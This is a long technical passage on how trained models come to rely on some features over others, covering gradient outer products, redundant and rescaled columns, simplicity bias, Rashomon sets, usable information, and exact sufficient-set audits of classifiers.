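For m(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² with independent standard normal features, a perfect fit gives the matrix computed earlier, with 8 in all four entries. Its square root has 2 in all four, so the new squared distance between two inputs is 2(Δ₁ + Δ₂)², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in the two features. Inputs with the same sum are at distance zero, and the next fit only involves learning a function of one number.

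Starting from the identity matrix gives every feature some weight, which avoids the trap at zero weights. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, "Laplace kernel" means the exponential of minus the unsquared distance in step 1. This kernel responds to a single feature exactly as Ruan and colleagues' kernel does if all other features have zero weight. But once other features have weight, the first derivative for a new feature is zero, so their results on main effects do not carry over.

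The slopes can reveal the subspace before the model predicts well. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study inputs whose d features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The target is a polynomial in a few linear combinations of the features. With d = 100 and a polynomial of degree 4, an ordinary kernel regression needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, rows to predict accurately. If the part of degree 2 or less involves all the relevant directions, the leading eigenvectors of G can recover them from about 100^2.5, or 100,000, rows. These figures ignore constant factors. By the definition used earlier, a finite table like this has no central subspace, so Zhu and colleagues' "central subspace" means the subspace they used to build the target.

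The theorem also assumes that no single feature makes up too much of the subspace. A direction that weights all 100 features equally meets this assumption best. If the target depends on one original column, the error bound grows with d instead of shrinking. The theorem therefore suits targets like the total of many exam marks better than targets that depend on a few features.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed inputs in the setting it studies, the relevant subspace's share of G's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) tends to zero, even if the slopes are averaged over fresh inputs. This need not contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the leading eigenvector can still be right when that share is small. For example, if the relevant direction has eigenvalue 1 and each of 1,000 irrelevant directions has eigenvalue 0.1, the relevant share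 is only 1 percent, but the leading eigenvector is the relevant direction. Someone who added up the diagonal entries to see which features matter would get almost entirely noise.

When the fit is repeated, more factors affect the outcome. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses the method for linear models, where the sequence of matrices depends on the data, the noise level and the regularisation.

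### Slopes that the data do not determine

When one column copies another, the data don't determine a model's slope for either feature alone. The earlier models f_w(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ make identical predictions on such data, but their slopes differ:

| Model | Gradient | Diagonal of G | Slope when both features rise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| w = 0 | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 |
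| w = 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1 |
| w = 10 | (10, −9) | 100 and 81 | 1 |

The data determine only the last column. Every input lies on the line x₁ = x₂, and only the slope along that line affects the predictions. The rest of G depends on the training procedure.

A recursive feature machine doesn't correct this. Suppose it fits linear models to the copied columns with almost no penalty. If its matrix A starts as the identity, every fit has w = 1/2. If A starts with 4 and 1 on its diagonal, which is equivalent to doubling the scale of the first column, every fit has w = 0.8.

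Near-copies cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, and Y = X₁. The model 2x₁ − x₂ has a mean squared error of only 0.01, but its gradient is (2, −1) instead of (1, 0). An accurate model can even have large slopes for an unrelated feature. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x₃) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope for x₃ by up to 10.

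Features with only a few possible values are a problem even if every combination occurs. When x₁ can only be 1 or −1, x₁ and x₁³ are equal, but their slopes are 1 and 3. The constant 1 and x₁² are also equal, but x₁² has a slope of 2 or −2, so G would list x₁ for a model that computes x₁², even though x₁ doesn't affect the output on any possible input. Zhu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because the kernels they study determine the slopes between the possible values, and these slopes are close to those of one particular polynomial, in which no feature is squared or raised to a higher power.

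G is still informative about the model because it is computed from the model. For f_w, it correctly shows how the output would respond to a change in either column, but it would be a mistake to treat those slopes as facts about Y.

### Extra columns when the boundary is unique

Trained models also depend on unneeded features for reasons other than copies and near-copies. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark, SCM3K, in which the minimal set is unique and known. It has 3,450 synthetic tables, each generated from a random causal graph in which every variable is a function of its parents plus noise. Each table has 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 features, and the formulas linking the variables come from six families, some linear and some nonlinear. The noise makes every combination of feature values possible, and Wan and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the Markov boundary is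 the least mean-sufficient set.

They trained six prediction methods on each table, once with all the features and once with only the true boundary, and compared the root mean squared errors on test data:

| Method | What it is | Median reduction in error with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | linear model that shrinks all its weights | 35% |
| MLP | ordinary neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | transformer pretrained on synthetic tables | 18% |
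| TabPFN | transformer pretrained on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | combination of many decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | linear model that sets many weights to zero | 2% |

The whole table contains all the information in the boundary, so the extra columns would do no harm with unlimited data. The reductions were small below 200 features and largest in wide tables where most columns were unneeded. XGBoost and LASSO gained little, probably because they already select features while they train. The type of formula made little difference.

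Least squares shows how the harm arises. Suppose the features are normal, the true model is linear, and the noise has variance σ². If a model uses p features that include the whole boundary and trains on n rows, its expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible error by

σ²p / (n − p − 1).

With n = 1,000 and σ = 1, this gives:

| Features used | Added squared error | Root mean squared error |
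|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 800 | 4.02 | 2.24 |

If the boundary has 20 features, restricting the model to them cuts the root mean squared error by about 10 percent in a table of 200 features and by about 55 percent in a table of 800. The formula applies only to least squares with more rows than features. If the 800 features are independent with variance 1, each of the 780 unneeded ones gets a random coefficient with a standard deviation of about 0.07. None of these coefficients is likely to be exactly zero, so the model's dependence set has all 800 features, although the least sufficient set has only 20.

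One remedy is to estimate the boundary first and then train on it. Wan and colleagues tried three existing discovery methods. GES, which searches over whole causal graphs, finished only 9.4 percent of the tables with 80 features within its computing budget, and none with 100. Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB, which search around the target, could handle tables with 200 features but not the wider tables where the boundary helps most. At 200 features, Grow-Shrink found 75 percent of the boundary on average, but only 57 percent of the features it selected belonged there. HITON-MB selected features with 82 percent accuracy, but it found less than half of the boundary.

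Whether these imperfect sets improved prediction depended on the predictor. At 200 features, ridge regression did better with Grow-Shrink's sets than with the full table in 98.9 percent of tasks, but TabPFN did so in only 37.4 percent. With HITON-MB's sets, TabPFN did better in 1.1 percent of tasks. Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated boundaries rarely beat the full table, which is too pessimistic for ridge regression on the wider tables.

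Leaving out a boundary feature usually hurts predictions more than including an unneeded one. In least squares, an extra feature adds roughly σ²/n to the error, which shrinks toward zero as the table gets longer. The error from a missing feature remains however many rows are added, unless other features make up for the lost information. In experiments that added features to the true boundary or removed features from it, removing them hurt performance more for every method reported. Wan and colleagues estimate that TabPFN does better with a selected set than with the full table only when the set contains more than about 80 percent of the boundary.

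A selected set can therefore give better predictions on new data than the full table, even if the set isn't sufficient. Leaving out a weak boundary feature loses a little information, but dropping hundreds of unneeded columns at the same time may improve predictions more than that loss harms them.

SCM3K consists entirely of simulated regression tasks, and Wan and colleagues did not tune the predictors separately for each table. SCM3K still shows that extra columns change what a model learns even when there is only one minimal set. It doesn't measure how much a model relies on each feature, because it compares two separately trained models. LASSO's small gap, for instance, does not show that LASSO used the boundary. In the earlier example of a feature with a near-copy at correlation 0.99, predicting from the near-copy raises the root mean squared error by only 1 percent. A LASSO model could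 rely on the near-copy instead of the boundary feature and still show a gap of that size.

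## Which of several equally informative features will a model use?

Suppose Y = X₁ and X₂ is a copy of X₁, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Every model f_w(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ then makes the same predictions on real data, so w depends on the training method.

Ridge regression penalises w₁² + w₂². For a given total weight, this penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so each copy gets a weight of 1/(2 + λ), which is just under one half when λ is small.

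The LASSO penalises |w₁| + |w₂|, which is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.7). Any split of the best total weight into two non-negative parts is therefore optimal, and the solution returned depends on the search algorithm. A common algorithm, coordinate descent, starts with zero weights and adjusts one at a time. It puts all the weight on whichever copy it adjusts first, because giving weight to the other copy wouldn't then reduce the error by more than it increased the penalty. Swapping the order of the two columns therefore changes the model's dependence set.

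A decision tree repeatedly splits the rows, each time using the feature and threshold that reduce the error most. Copies of a feature always tie. If the software breaks ties in favour of the first column, the tree uses only x₁. If it breaks them at random, a tree with many splits will probably use both.

### Units and repetition

Now let X₂ = 10·X₁, as when a table gives a length in both centimetres and millimetres. Each column still determines the other, but zero error now requires w₁ + 10·w₂ = 1. The solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂² is (1/101, 10/101). When x₁ = 1, the first column contributes 1/101 to the prediction and the second contributes 10 × 10/101 = 100/101, or about 99 percent. A column with larger numbers needs less weight for the same effect, so a penalty on weights makes the model rely on it more.

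The same thing can happen without a penalty. In gradient descent, each step changes the weights by a multiple of (1, 10), because the second column is always ten times the first. Starting from zero, the weights stay on the line along (1, 10) and end at the same solution. Other methods end elsewhere:

| Method | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Share of the prediction from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, or ridge with a tiny penalty | 1/101 | 10/101 | 99% |
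| Equal-sized steps for both weights, from zero | 1/11 | 1/11 | 91% |
| LASSO with a tiny penalty | 0 | 1/10 | 100% |
| Ridge with a tiny penalty, after rescaling both columns to variance 1 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 50% |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

All these models make the same predictions on every row that can occur, apart from the effect of the tiny penalties. The change of units doesn't affect trees, because their splits depend only on the order of the values.

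Repetition has a similar effect to scale. Suppose ten pixels of an image always have the same value, nine in the background and one in the object. Ridge gives each pixel the same weight, so the background accounts for 90 percent of the prediction.

### Easy and hard properties

The features available to a neural network are often properties of the input, such as an object's colour or shape, that it has to compute from many pixels or columns. Two properties can be equally informative even if one is much harder to compute.

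Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which two properties each determined the label. They tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the network's internal activations. Colour was easier to read than shape when both determined the label, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights.

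A network may represent a property without using it, so they also tested use directly, with 32-bit inputs. Half of the bits indicated the label through a linear function, and the other half through an exclusive-or, like the two coins in earlier examples. The network relied more on the linear property even when it matched the label in only 80 percent of cases and the exclusive-or matched in 90 percent. The network had only 256 training examples, which may partly explain this preference.

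Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference. Their tables had 50 columns, each of which determined the label by itself. One column needed a single threshold to separate the two classes. In the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, which takes four thresholds. There are thus 50 minimal sufficient sets, with one column each. (Before training, they rotated the inputs at random, so the networks received mixtures of these columns.)

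Shuffling the simple column across rows reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others together had no effect. The networks could learn the complex columns, since they reached 100 percent accuracy when the simple one was missing. Image networks shown pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4 percent accuracy.

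In another experiment, the simple column predicted the label in only 95 percent of cases, while the other columns, now with seven bands, still determined it completely. The networks relied on the simple column anyway and misclassified about 5 percent of the test data. This column belongs to no minimal sufficient set, because it isn't sufficient alone and adds nothing to any of the others. The networks probably relied on it because training changes weights only while there is error to reduce. Once they fitted nearly all the training rows, little error remained to move them toward the harder columns.

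### Separating ease from information

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied the *predictivity* and *availability* of two properties. Predictivity is how often a property indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it. They represented each property as a number, multiplied it by a chosen scale, and embedded it in a 100-dimensional input. Because using both properties can be optimal, they compared each network's reliance on them with that of the best possible classifier.

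When each property was right 90 percent of the time, the networks over-relied on the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the larger-scale one even when it was less predictive. In images where the properties were the colours of a circle and a square, making one shape larger had the same effect.

Linear networks showed little such bias because the two properties in these experiments were correlated but not exact copies, so the data determined a single best linear classifier. Changing a property's units then changes its weight but not its contribution. The 99 percent above came from exact copies, where many combinations of weights fit the data equally well and the scale can determine which one the network learns.

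Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the property with the larger product a·μ, where a is the property's scale and μ is the distance from the class average to the decision boundary. Predictivities of 90 and 85 percent correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive property once its scale is more than about 1.24 times as large. The rule doesn't give the size of the difference in sensitivity. It also assumes that the cases in each class lie close together, which fits poorly with properties that are wrong 10 or 15 percent of the time.

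Outside such constructed data, a feature's availability, or how easily a model can pick it up, is hard to separate from how informative it is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a misleading feature and found that it rose as the feature became more correlated with the true label.

### More data can change the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain these preferences by counting bits. Suppose we want to send someone the labels of N training rows as briefly as possible. We can send a model first and then whatever extra information the model needs to reproduce the labels. The expected total is

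bits to describe the model + N × bits per row.

If a model based on shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on colour but saves 0.2 bits per row, colour gives the shorter total message below 10,000 rows and shape gives the shorter one above that. If the two features were equally informative, shape would save nothing per row, and colour would give the shorter message for any number of rows.

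They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where networks had to tell whether a digit was below or above 5. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable, and as the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape. In a second setting, small watermarks were harder to learn than shape but more predictive, and more data made the networks switch from shape to watermarks. The predicted and actual training-set sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

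This strongly supports the account, but its measure of complexity also comes from training. Marty and colleagues estimate a model's description length from how quickly a network learns each property when the others are uninformative. They therefore use separate learning curves to predict which property a network will use when several are equally informative, and they don't define simplicity independently of learning.

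The account also leaves out limits on training time. Paren (2026, *Sometimes less is more*) trained networks on data with five easy properties, each of which gave the right answer 60 percent of the time, and a hard one that always did. Each property depended on whether a hidden half of some group of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With 8,000 training examples, both an ordinary network and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, generally failed to use the hard property when it involved ten or more bits.

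The ordinary network improved with an unlimited supply of new examples and the same number of training steps, but the Transformer often did worse. Counting bits doesn't explain this. In related experiments, Paren found that Transformers learned more slowly from more varied data and sometimes didn't fit the training set. The comparison between architectures is rough, because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

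### Vision and language models

Models trained on large collections of images and text also rely on some features more than others, although it is harder to say why. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which a word such as "red" appears in green ink. Eight models, including CLIP, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, overwhelmingly followed the word rather than the ink colour. But on more realistic pictures, CLIP followed the text when it was prominent and the colour when the picture looked more like an icon or had strong colours.

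None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, and nobody controlled how informative words and colours were in their training data. The models could therefore rely on words because words are easier to use or because they were more informative. Tests with conflicting clues can also mislead. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that a well-known test of this kind confuses how noticeable a clue is with how much a model depends on it.

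Some evidence about language models comes from preference models, which learn from human judgments to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that several superficial features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with these models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. This suggests that the models rely on such features, but an unmeasured property correlated with them could produce the same numbers.

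*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that language models learn easy clues first. A model can often predict the next word from a memorised phrase, a stylistic habit or the meaning of the passage. Learning any one of these lowers the loss, even if the model has not learned the others. The paper proposes training more often on examples that are difficult for the model, or on rephrased versions of them.

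### A range of reliance instead of one value

Models that predict equally well may rely on a feature to different degrees. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define *model class reliance* as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in a *Rashomon set*. This set contains every model in a given class whose expected loss exceeds that of a reference model by at most a tolerance ε.

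In this literature, reliance usually means how much the loss rises when random values replace the feature's own. For linear models, the weights themselves are easier to follow. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, the noise has variance 1, and X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ. If we fix w₁ and choose the best w₂, the mean squared error exceeds its minimum by (w₁ − 1)²(1 − ρ²). A model with weight w₁ can therefore be in the Rashomon set as long as w₁ is within √(ε/(1 − ρ²)) of 1. With ε = 0.01, which allows a 1 percent higher error, the ranges are:

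| Correlation | Lowest w₁ | Highest w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.999 | −1.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At correlation 0.99, every model in the set uses x₁. At 0.999, some models ignore it and others give it the wrong sign.

The range depends on ε and on the class of models. When the class contains every function and ε = 0, some model in the set does not use feature i if and only if the other features are mean-sufficient. The features that every model in the set uses are therefore the ones in every minimal mean-sufficient set.

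Separate ranges for each feature can hide how the features replace one another. For f_w with w between 0 and 1, the weights of the two copies always sum to 1, so a model that ignores one copy must give full weight to the other. The separate ranges, each from 0 to 1, don't rule out a good model that ignores both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on all the features. Plotting the weights of f_w in the same way shows the constraint, because the points lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

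The estimates also depend on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of importance for Rashomon sets are unstable. Even a stable range wouldn't be enough for an auditor to determine where a particular model falls within it. At correlation 0.99, for example, w₁ could be 0.3 or 1.7.

### When equally accurate models meet new data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found that such models can behave very differently when used in new conditions, even when they differ only in the random seed used for training.

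In the copied-column example, suppose X₁ and X₂ come from two sensors that always agreed during training, and the second later starts reading one unit too high. The output of f_w then changes by 1 − w, which adds (1 − w)² to the mean squared error. The increase is 0 for w = 1, 0.25 for w = 1/2, 1 for w = 0 and 81 for w = 10.

More rows from the same source don't help, because the two sensors agree in those too. Data in which they disagree would help, and so would a reason to trust one more than the other.

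### Information that a learner cannot extract

Sufficiency also ignores how hard a feature is to use. Suppose X₁ is a long record of a patient's test results and X₂ is the same record encrypted with a fixed secret key. Each determines the other, so {2} is sufficient whenever {1} is. But a learner without the key would probably find no usable relation between X₂ and Y. (The record has to be long. Encrypting a yes-or-no feature this way would at most swap its two values, which any learner could handle.)

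Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors. Each predictor in V turns an input into probabilities for Y. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average value of −log₂(the probability given to the actual Y) that any member of V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) for the lowest value without any input. The *usable information* is

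I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. In the earlier example, Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins comes up heads. With all predictors allowed, the coins provide one bit of information about Y. If V contains only logistic regressions on the two coins, the best prediction is always a probability of one half, so the coins provide zero bits.

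If we add a column X₃ that records whether the coins differ, logistic regression can use it, so the usable information rises to one bit. Ordinary mutual information can't increase, because X₃ is computed from the old columns. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is not a contradiction, because the transformation only makes existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decrypting a text as another example.

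Usable information can break ties between minimal sets. In the coin example, {1, 2} and {3} are both minimal sufficient sets, but only {3} provides the full bit to logistic regression. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures how much usable information one variable adds to another for predictors in V. One could use it to look for a smallest set of features to which the rest add no usable information.

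Such a set need not be unique, even when every combination of feature values occurs. A decision stump is a decision tree with one split, so it can use only one feature. Let Y be the number of heads in two independent fair coin flips. A stump given either coin gains half a bit of information about Y, and a stump given both gains no more. Relative to stumps, {1} and {2} are therefore both minimal sufficient sets, although the only minimal sufficient set in the ordinary sense is {1, 2}.

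Exact copies also remain tied under any family that treats the columns alike. X₁ and 10·X₁ remain tied too if V allows weights of any size, because usable information does not depend on the penalties and starting points that determine which one a model uses.

The family V can also include predictors that training would never find. A network large enough to decrypt the record could have the secret key built into its weights. If V contains all networks of that size, the encrypted record provides as much usable information as the original, but gradient descent could not realistically find the key.

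A model may rely on a weaker predictor even when training can find a better one. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues with the 95 percent column, networks trained on the complex columns alone reached 100 percent accuracy, so those columns provided more usable information than the simple one. With all the columns available, the same networks used only the simple one.

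## Can the features a fixed model uses be listed exactly?

Whether a table has one minimal sufficient set depends on which combinations of feature values occur in it, and an analyst cannot change those. But we can run a trained model f on any combination we choose. On a product domain, the splicing argument applies to f itself, so f has a least sufficient set, which is its dependence set.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove the uniqueness of this set for classifiers with yes-or-no features. They call a set S a *global sufficient reason* if the features in S fix the output whatever values the other features take:

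f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for all inputs x and z.

The input on the left takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. Every classifier has exactly one global sufficient reason that stops being sufficient if we drop any of its features.

Deleting unneeded features one at a time finds the minimal sufficient set. Unlike in the table with a copied column, the order of deletion cannot change the result. If two inputs differ only in feature i and get different outputs, every sufficient set must include i, so i can never be deleted. If no such pair exists, changing i never changes the output, so i can always be deleted. We can therefore test each feature separately, without searching through sets of features.

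### A digit classifier on two domains

The number of blocks the decision tree needed depended on the domain, with eleven on one and fifteen on another. Simas made the inputs by adding up the pixel values in each 2 × 2 block of an 8 × 8 image and sorting the sums into four levels. The tree, trained on 1,257 images, had 121 leaves and classified 76.7 percent of the 540 held-out images correctly. The audit only identifies which blocks reproduce the tree's predictions, right or wrong, so the tree's accuracy doesn't matter here.

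For every pair of the 510 distinct held-out inputs that received different predictions, Simas listed the blocks in which the two inputs differ. A sufficient set must contain at least one block from every list. Only nineteen of the 21,203 different lists mattered, because each of the others contained all the blocks of a shorter list, and any set with a block from the shorter list also has one from the longer list. Sixteen blocks give 65,536 possible sets, few enough to try them all. The smallest sufficient sets are five sets of eleven blocks. Four larger sets are also inclusion-minimal, for a total of nine.

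There are several answers because most lists leave a choice. Bassan and colleagues give the example of the lists {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The set {2, 4} includes a feature from each, but so do {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}. These cannot be all the lists for a classifier on the full domain, although Bassan and colleagues present them that way. If changing features 1 and 2 together changes the output, then changing them one at a time must change it at one of the two steps. So either {1} or {2} is also a list, and that feature has to be in the set. The same argument removes every choice on the full domain. Among the 510 held-out inputs, the input with only the first change made is often missing, so the choice remains.

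Simas could find which blocks the tree depends on without running it on all 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, inputs in the full domain. Each leaf covers a range of values for every block and gives one prediction. If two leaves have different predictions and their ranges overlap on every block except block 1, we can pick the same values for the other fifteen blocks and get two inputs that differ only in block 1 but receive different predictions, so the tree depends on block 1. The 121 leaves form only 7,260 pairs, so a computer can check them quickly. The tree depends on every block except block 13, in the bottom left corner.

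The eleven-block set that Simas compared with this result also leaves out blocks 1, 4, 5 and 14, and the audit found such a pair of inputs for each of them. The pair for block 1 is enough by itself to refute the eleven-block set on the full domain. Its two inputs get different predictions but have the same values in all eleven retained blocks, so no rule that uses only those blocks can reproduce both.

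The inputs in such a pair need not look like digits, because the method accepts any values that the two leaves allow. The full domain includes an image with the highest level of ink in all sixteen blocks. The held-out inputs, however, are only a sample and cover about one in eight million of the possible combinations. Simas points out that excluding implausible inputs would require an independent reason for calling them implausible, and then another audit.

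### Which inputs should count?

Over the full domain, there is one list of the features the model uses, but it reflects the model's behaviour on inputs that may never occur. A restricted domain is more realistic but may allow several lists. Researchers have discussed this choice mostly for local sufficient subsets, which explain single predictions.

In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) argue for restricting the domain to possible inputs. Suppose doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. The explanation "the patient took A and did not take B" is then longer than necessary, since taking A implies not taking B. They treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so two classifiers that agree on every possible input have the same explanations. They prove that every minimal explanation on the full domain contains one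 that works on the restricted domain, so the restriction can shorten the shortest explanation but cannot lengthen it.

Constraints on which inputs are possible can make explanations much smaller. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted such constraints from data automatically, including the rule that anyone listed as a husband is married. For small neural networks that predicted income, these rules cut the average size of the smallest explanation from 7.5 features to 3.0. They also object to counterexamples like the pairs above, because these may describe people who cannot exist. In one of their examples, changing a man's marital status to "married" changes the prediction, but his other values, together with a rule from the data, imply that he is separated.

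That objection holds only if the rule does. Every rule that Yu and colleagues extracted held throughout the training data, and on average the rules were more than 99 percent accurate on new data. But there were about 2,000 rules per data set. If each rule fails for 1 percent of new rows, the average new row breaks 20 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but explanations for those rows may be wrong if they rely on the broken rules. Yu and colleagues partly address this by identifying which rules each explanation relies on, so that a reader can reject the doubtful ones.

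Even a correct constraint may stop holding. Simas describes a control system with two inputs, a commanded mode and a confirmed mode, which a safety interlock keeps equal. In normal operation, either input alone determines the system's response. If the interlock fails, the two can disagree, and the response depends on both. Removing one input as redundant would remove the system's means of detecting the fault.

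Restricting the domain can also produce explanations that use features the model ignores. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, consider two yes-or-no features where x₂ is always 1 if x₁ is 1. The classifier outputs the opposite of x₁ and ignores x₂. When both features are 0, "x₂ = 0" is a sufficient explanation, because it implies that x₁ is 0 too. In another of their examples, there are eleven features, x₁₁ is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are 1, and the classifier outputs x₁₁. If all eleven features are 1, any five of the first ten explain the output, which gives 252 minimal explanations that leave out the only feature the classifier uses.

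Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. In the first example, "x₁ = 0" covers both (0, 0) and (0, 1), while "x₂ = 0" covers only (0, 0), so only the explanation with x₁ remains. This works because x₂ = 0 implies x₁ = 0, but not the reverse. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, both explanations would cover the same inputs. Their strictest definition would then keep only one, possibly the one with the unused feature.

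Adding knowledge about the domain can also increase the number of explanations. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict whether X had won a game of noughts and crosses. One finished board had 8 minimal explanations without any constraints, 11 once they ruled out squares containing both an X and an O, and 46 once they also required that X moves first and the players take turns.

Even the measured quality of an explanation tool depends on the domain. Yu and colleagues tested Anchor, a tool that looks for sufficient features by sampling, on *decision lists* (models made of if-then rules). Only 24 percent of Anchor's explanations were sufficient on the full domain, but 74 percent of the same explanations, for the same models, were sufficient on the domain restricted by the extracted rules.

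I would not expect one domain to suit every purpose.

A hospital that wants to stop recording a measurement only needs to know whether its other measurements can replace that one for real patients, so the restricted domain is enough as long as its constraints hold. The auditor of the moving company's hiring model needs the full domain, because a woman who lifts well may apply, even if none has so far.

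### The cost of an exact answer

Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard it is to compute exact answers for different kinds of model on the full domain. Some problems take *polynomial* time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Others are *coNP-complete*. For these, one pair of inputs can prove that a set is insufficient, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no such pair exists, and most computer scientists believe no such method is possible. Counting problems that are *#P-complete* are probably harder still.

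| Model with yes-or-no features | Is this set sufficient? | Is some set of at most k features sufficient? | How often does this set fix the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear classifier | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete |

Trees are easy because we can compare their leaves in pairs, as in the digit audit. The result for linear classifiers is more surprising, since their weights are in plain view. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when

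3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ + 14x₄ + 0.5x₅ > 17.25.

Feature 5 matters only if some of the other four weights add up to exactly 17. The weights 3 and 14 do, and adding 0.5 then takes the total past the threshold. If we raise the threshold to 18.25, feature 5 matters only if some of the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 add up to 18. None do, so the classifier does not depend on feature 5, although its weight is still 0.5. With four other features there are only sixteen sums to check, but with sixty there are more than 10¹⁸. Deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, from which Bassan and colleagues derive their result.

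Many real linear models avoid this difficulty. If the weights are whole numbers that add up to 10,000, there are at most 10,001 different sums, which a computer can list easily. If the model outputs the weighted sum itself instead of a yes-or-no decision, it depends on exactly the features with non-zero weights.

It is hard to list exactly which features a neural network uses, because a feature may matter only for inputs that are hard to find. In a construction much like one Simas uses, a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 0, and otherwise outputs the value of a complicated formula in the other features. The model depends on x₁ only if the formula is 0 for some combination of values, and checking this may require trying every combination.

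We can check each feature separately, so a network with 1,000 features needs 1,000 checks. Bassan and colleagues suggest using *neural network verifiers*, programs that either find an input with a stated property or prove that none exists. To check feature i, we can give the verifier two copies of the network that share every input except i, and use it to determine whether their outputs can differ. Even a single check may take impractically long.

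On a restricted domain, where only some inputs are allowed, we can't decide on each feature separately, because whether we need one can depend on which others we keep. We have to choose a whole set and then check that it is sufficient. Simas proves that if circuits compute both the model's output and whether an input is allowed, finding a sufficient set of limited size is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than coNP.

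If the domain is a list of rows instead, checking a set is easy, and deleting features one at a time quickly gives an inclusion-minimal set. Finding the smallest set is still hard in general. A *greedy* search, which keeps adding the feature that separates the most remaining pairs, is fast and found an eleven-block set for the digit classifier. A greedy set can be larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

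A model's structure sometimes makes an exact answer easy to find. If swapping the values of any two features never changes the output, as in a model that counts how many of its features are "yes", the model depends on either all of its features or none. Two inputs with different outputs are then enough to show that it depends on all of them.

### What exact and approximate methods can handle

In 2022, Yu and colleagues computed exact explanations of single predictions for two kinds of model that are harder to analyse than one tree. Their boosted-tree models had 25 trees of depth 3 for each class. Their networks were *binarized*, meaning that weights and activations could take only two values, and the largest had layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 units. Without the extracted rules, an explanation took 0.08 seconds on average for the boosted trees and 0.2 seconds for the networks. Anchor took about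 11 seconds for the networks, so the exact method was also faster at this scale.

These models are tiny compared with the networks in commercial use, and the experiments didn't test how large a network an exact method could handle. The timings also don't apply to finding the whole dependence set, because that is a different task from finding features that fix one prediction.

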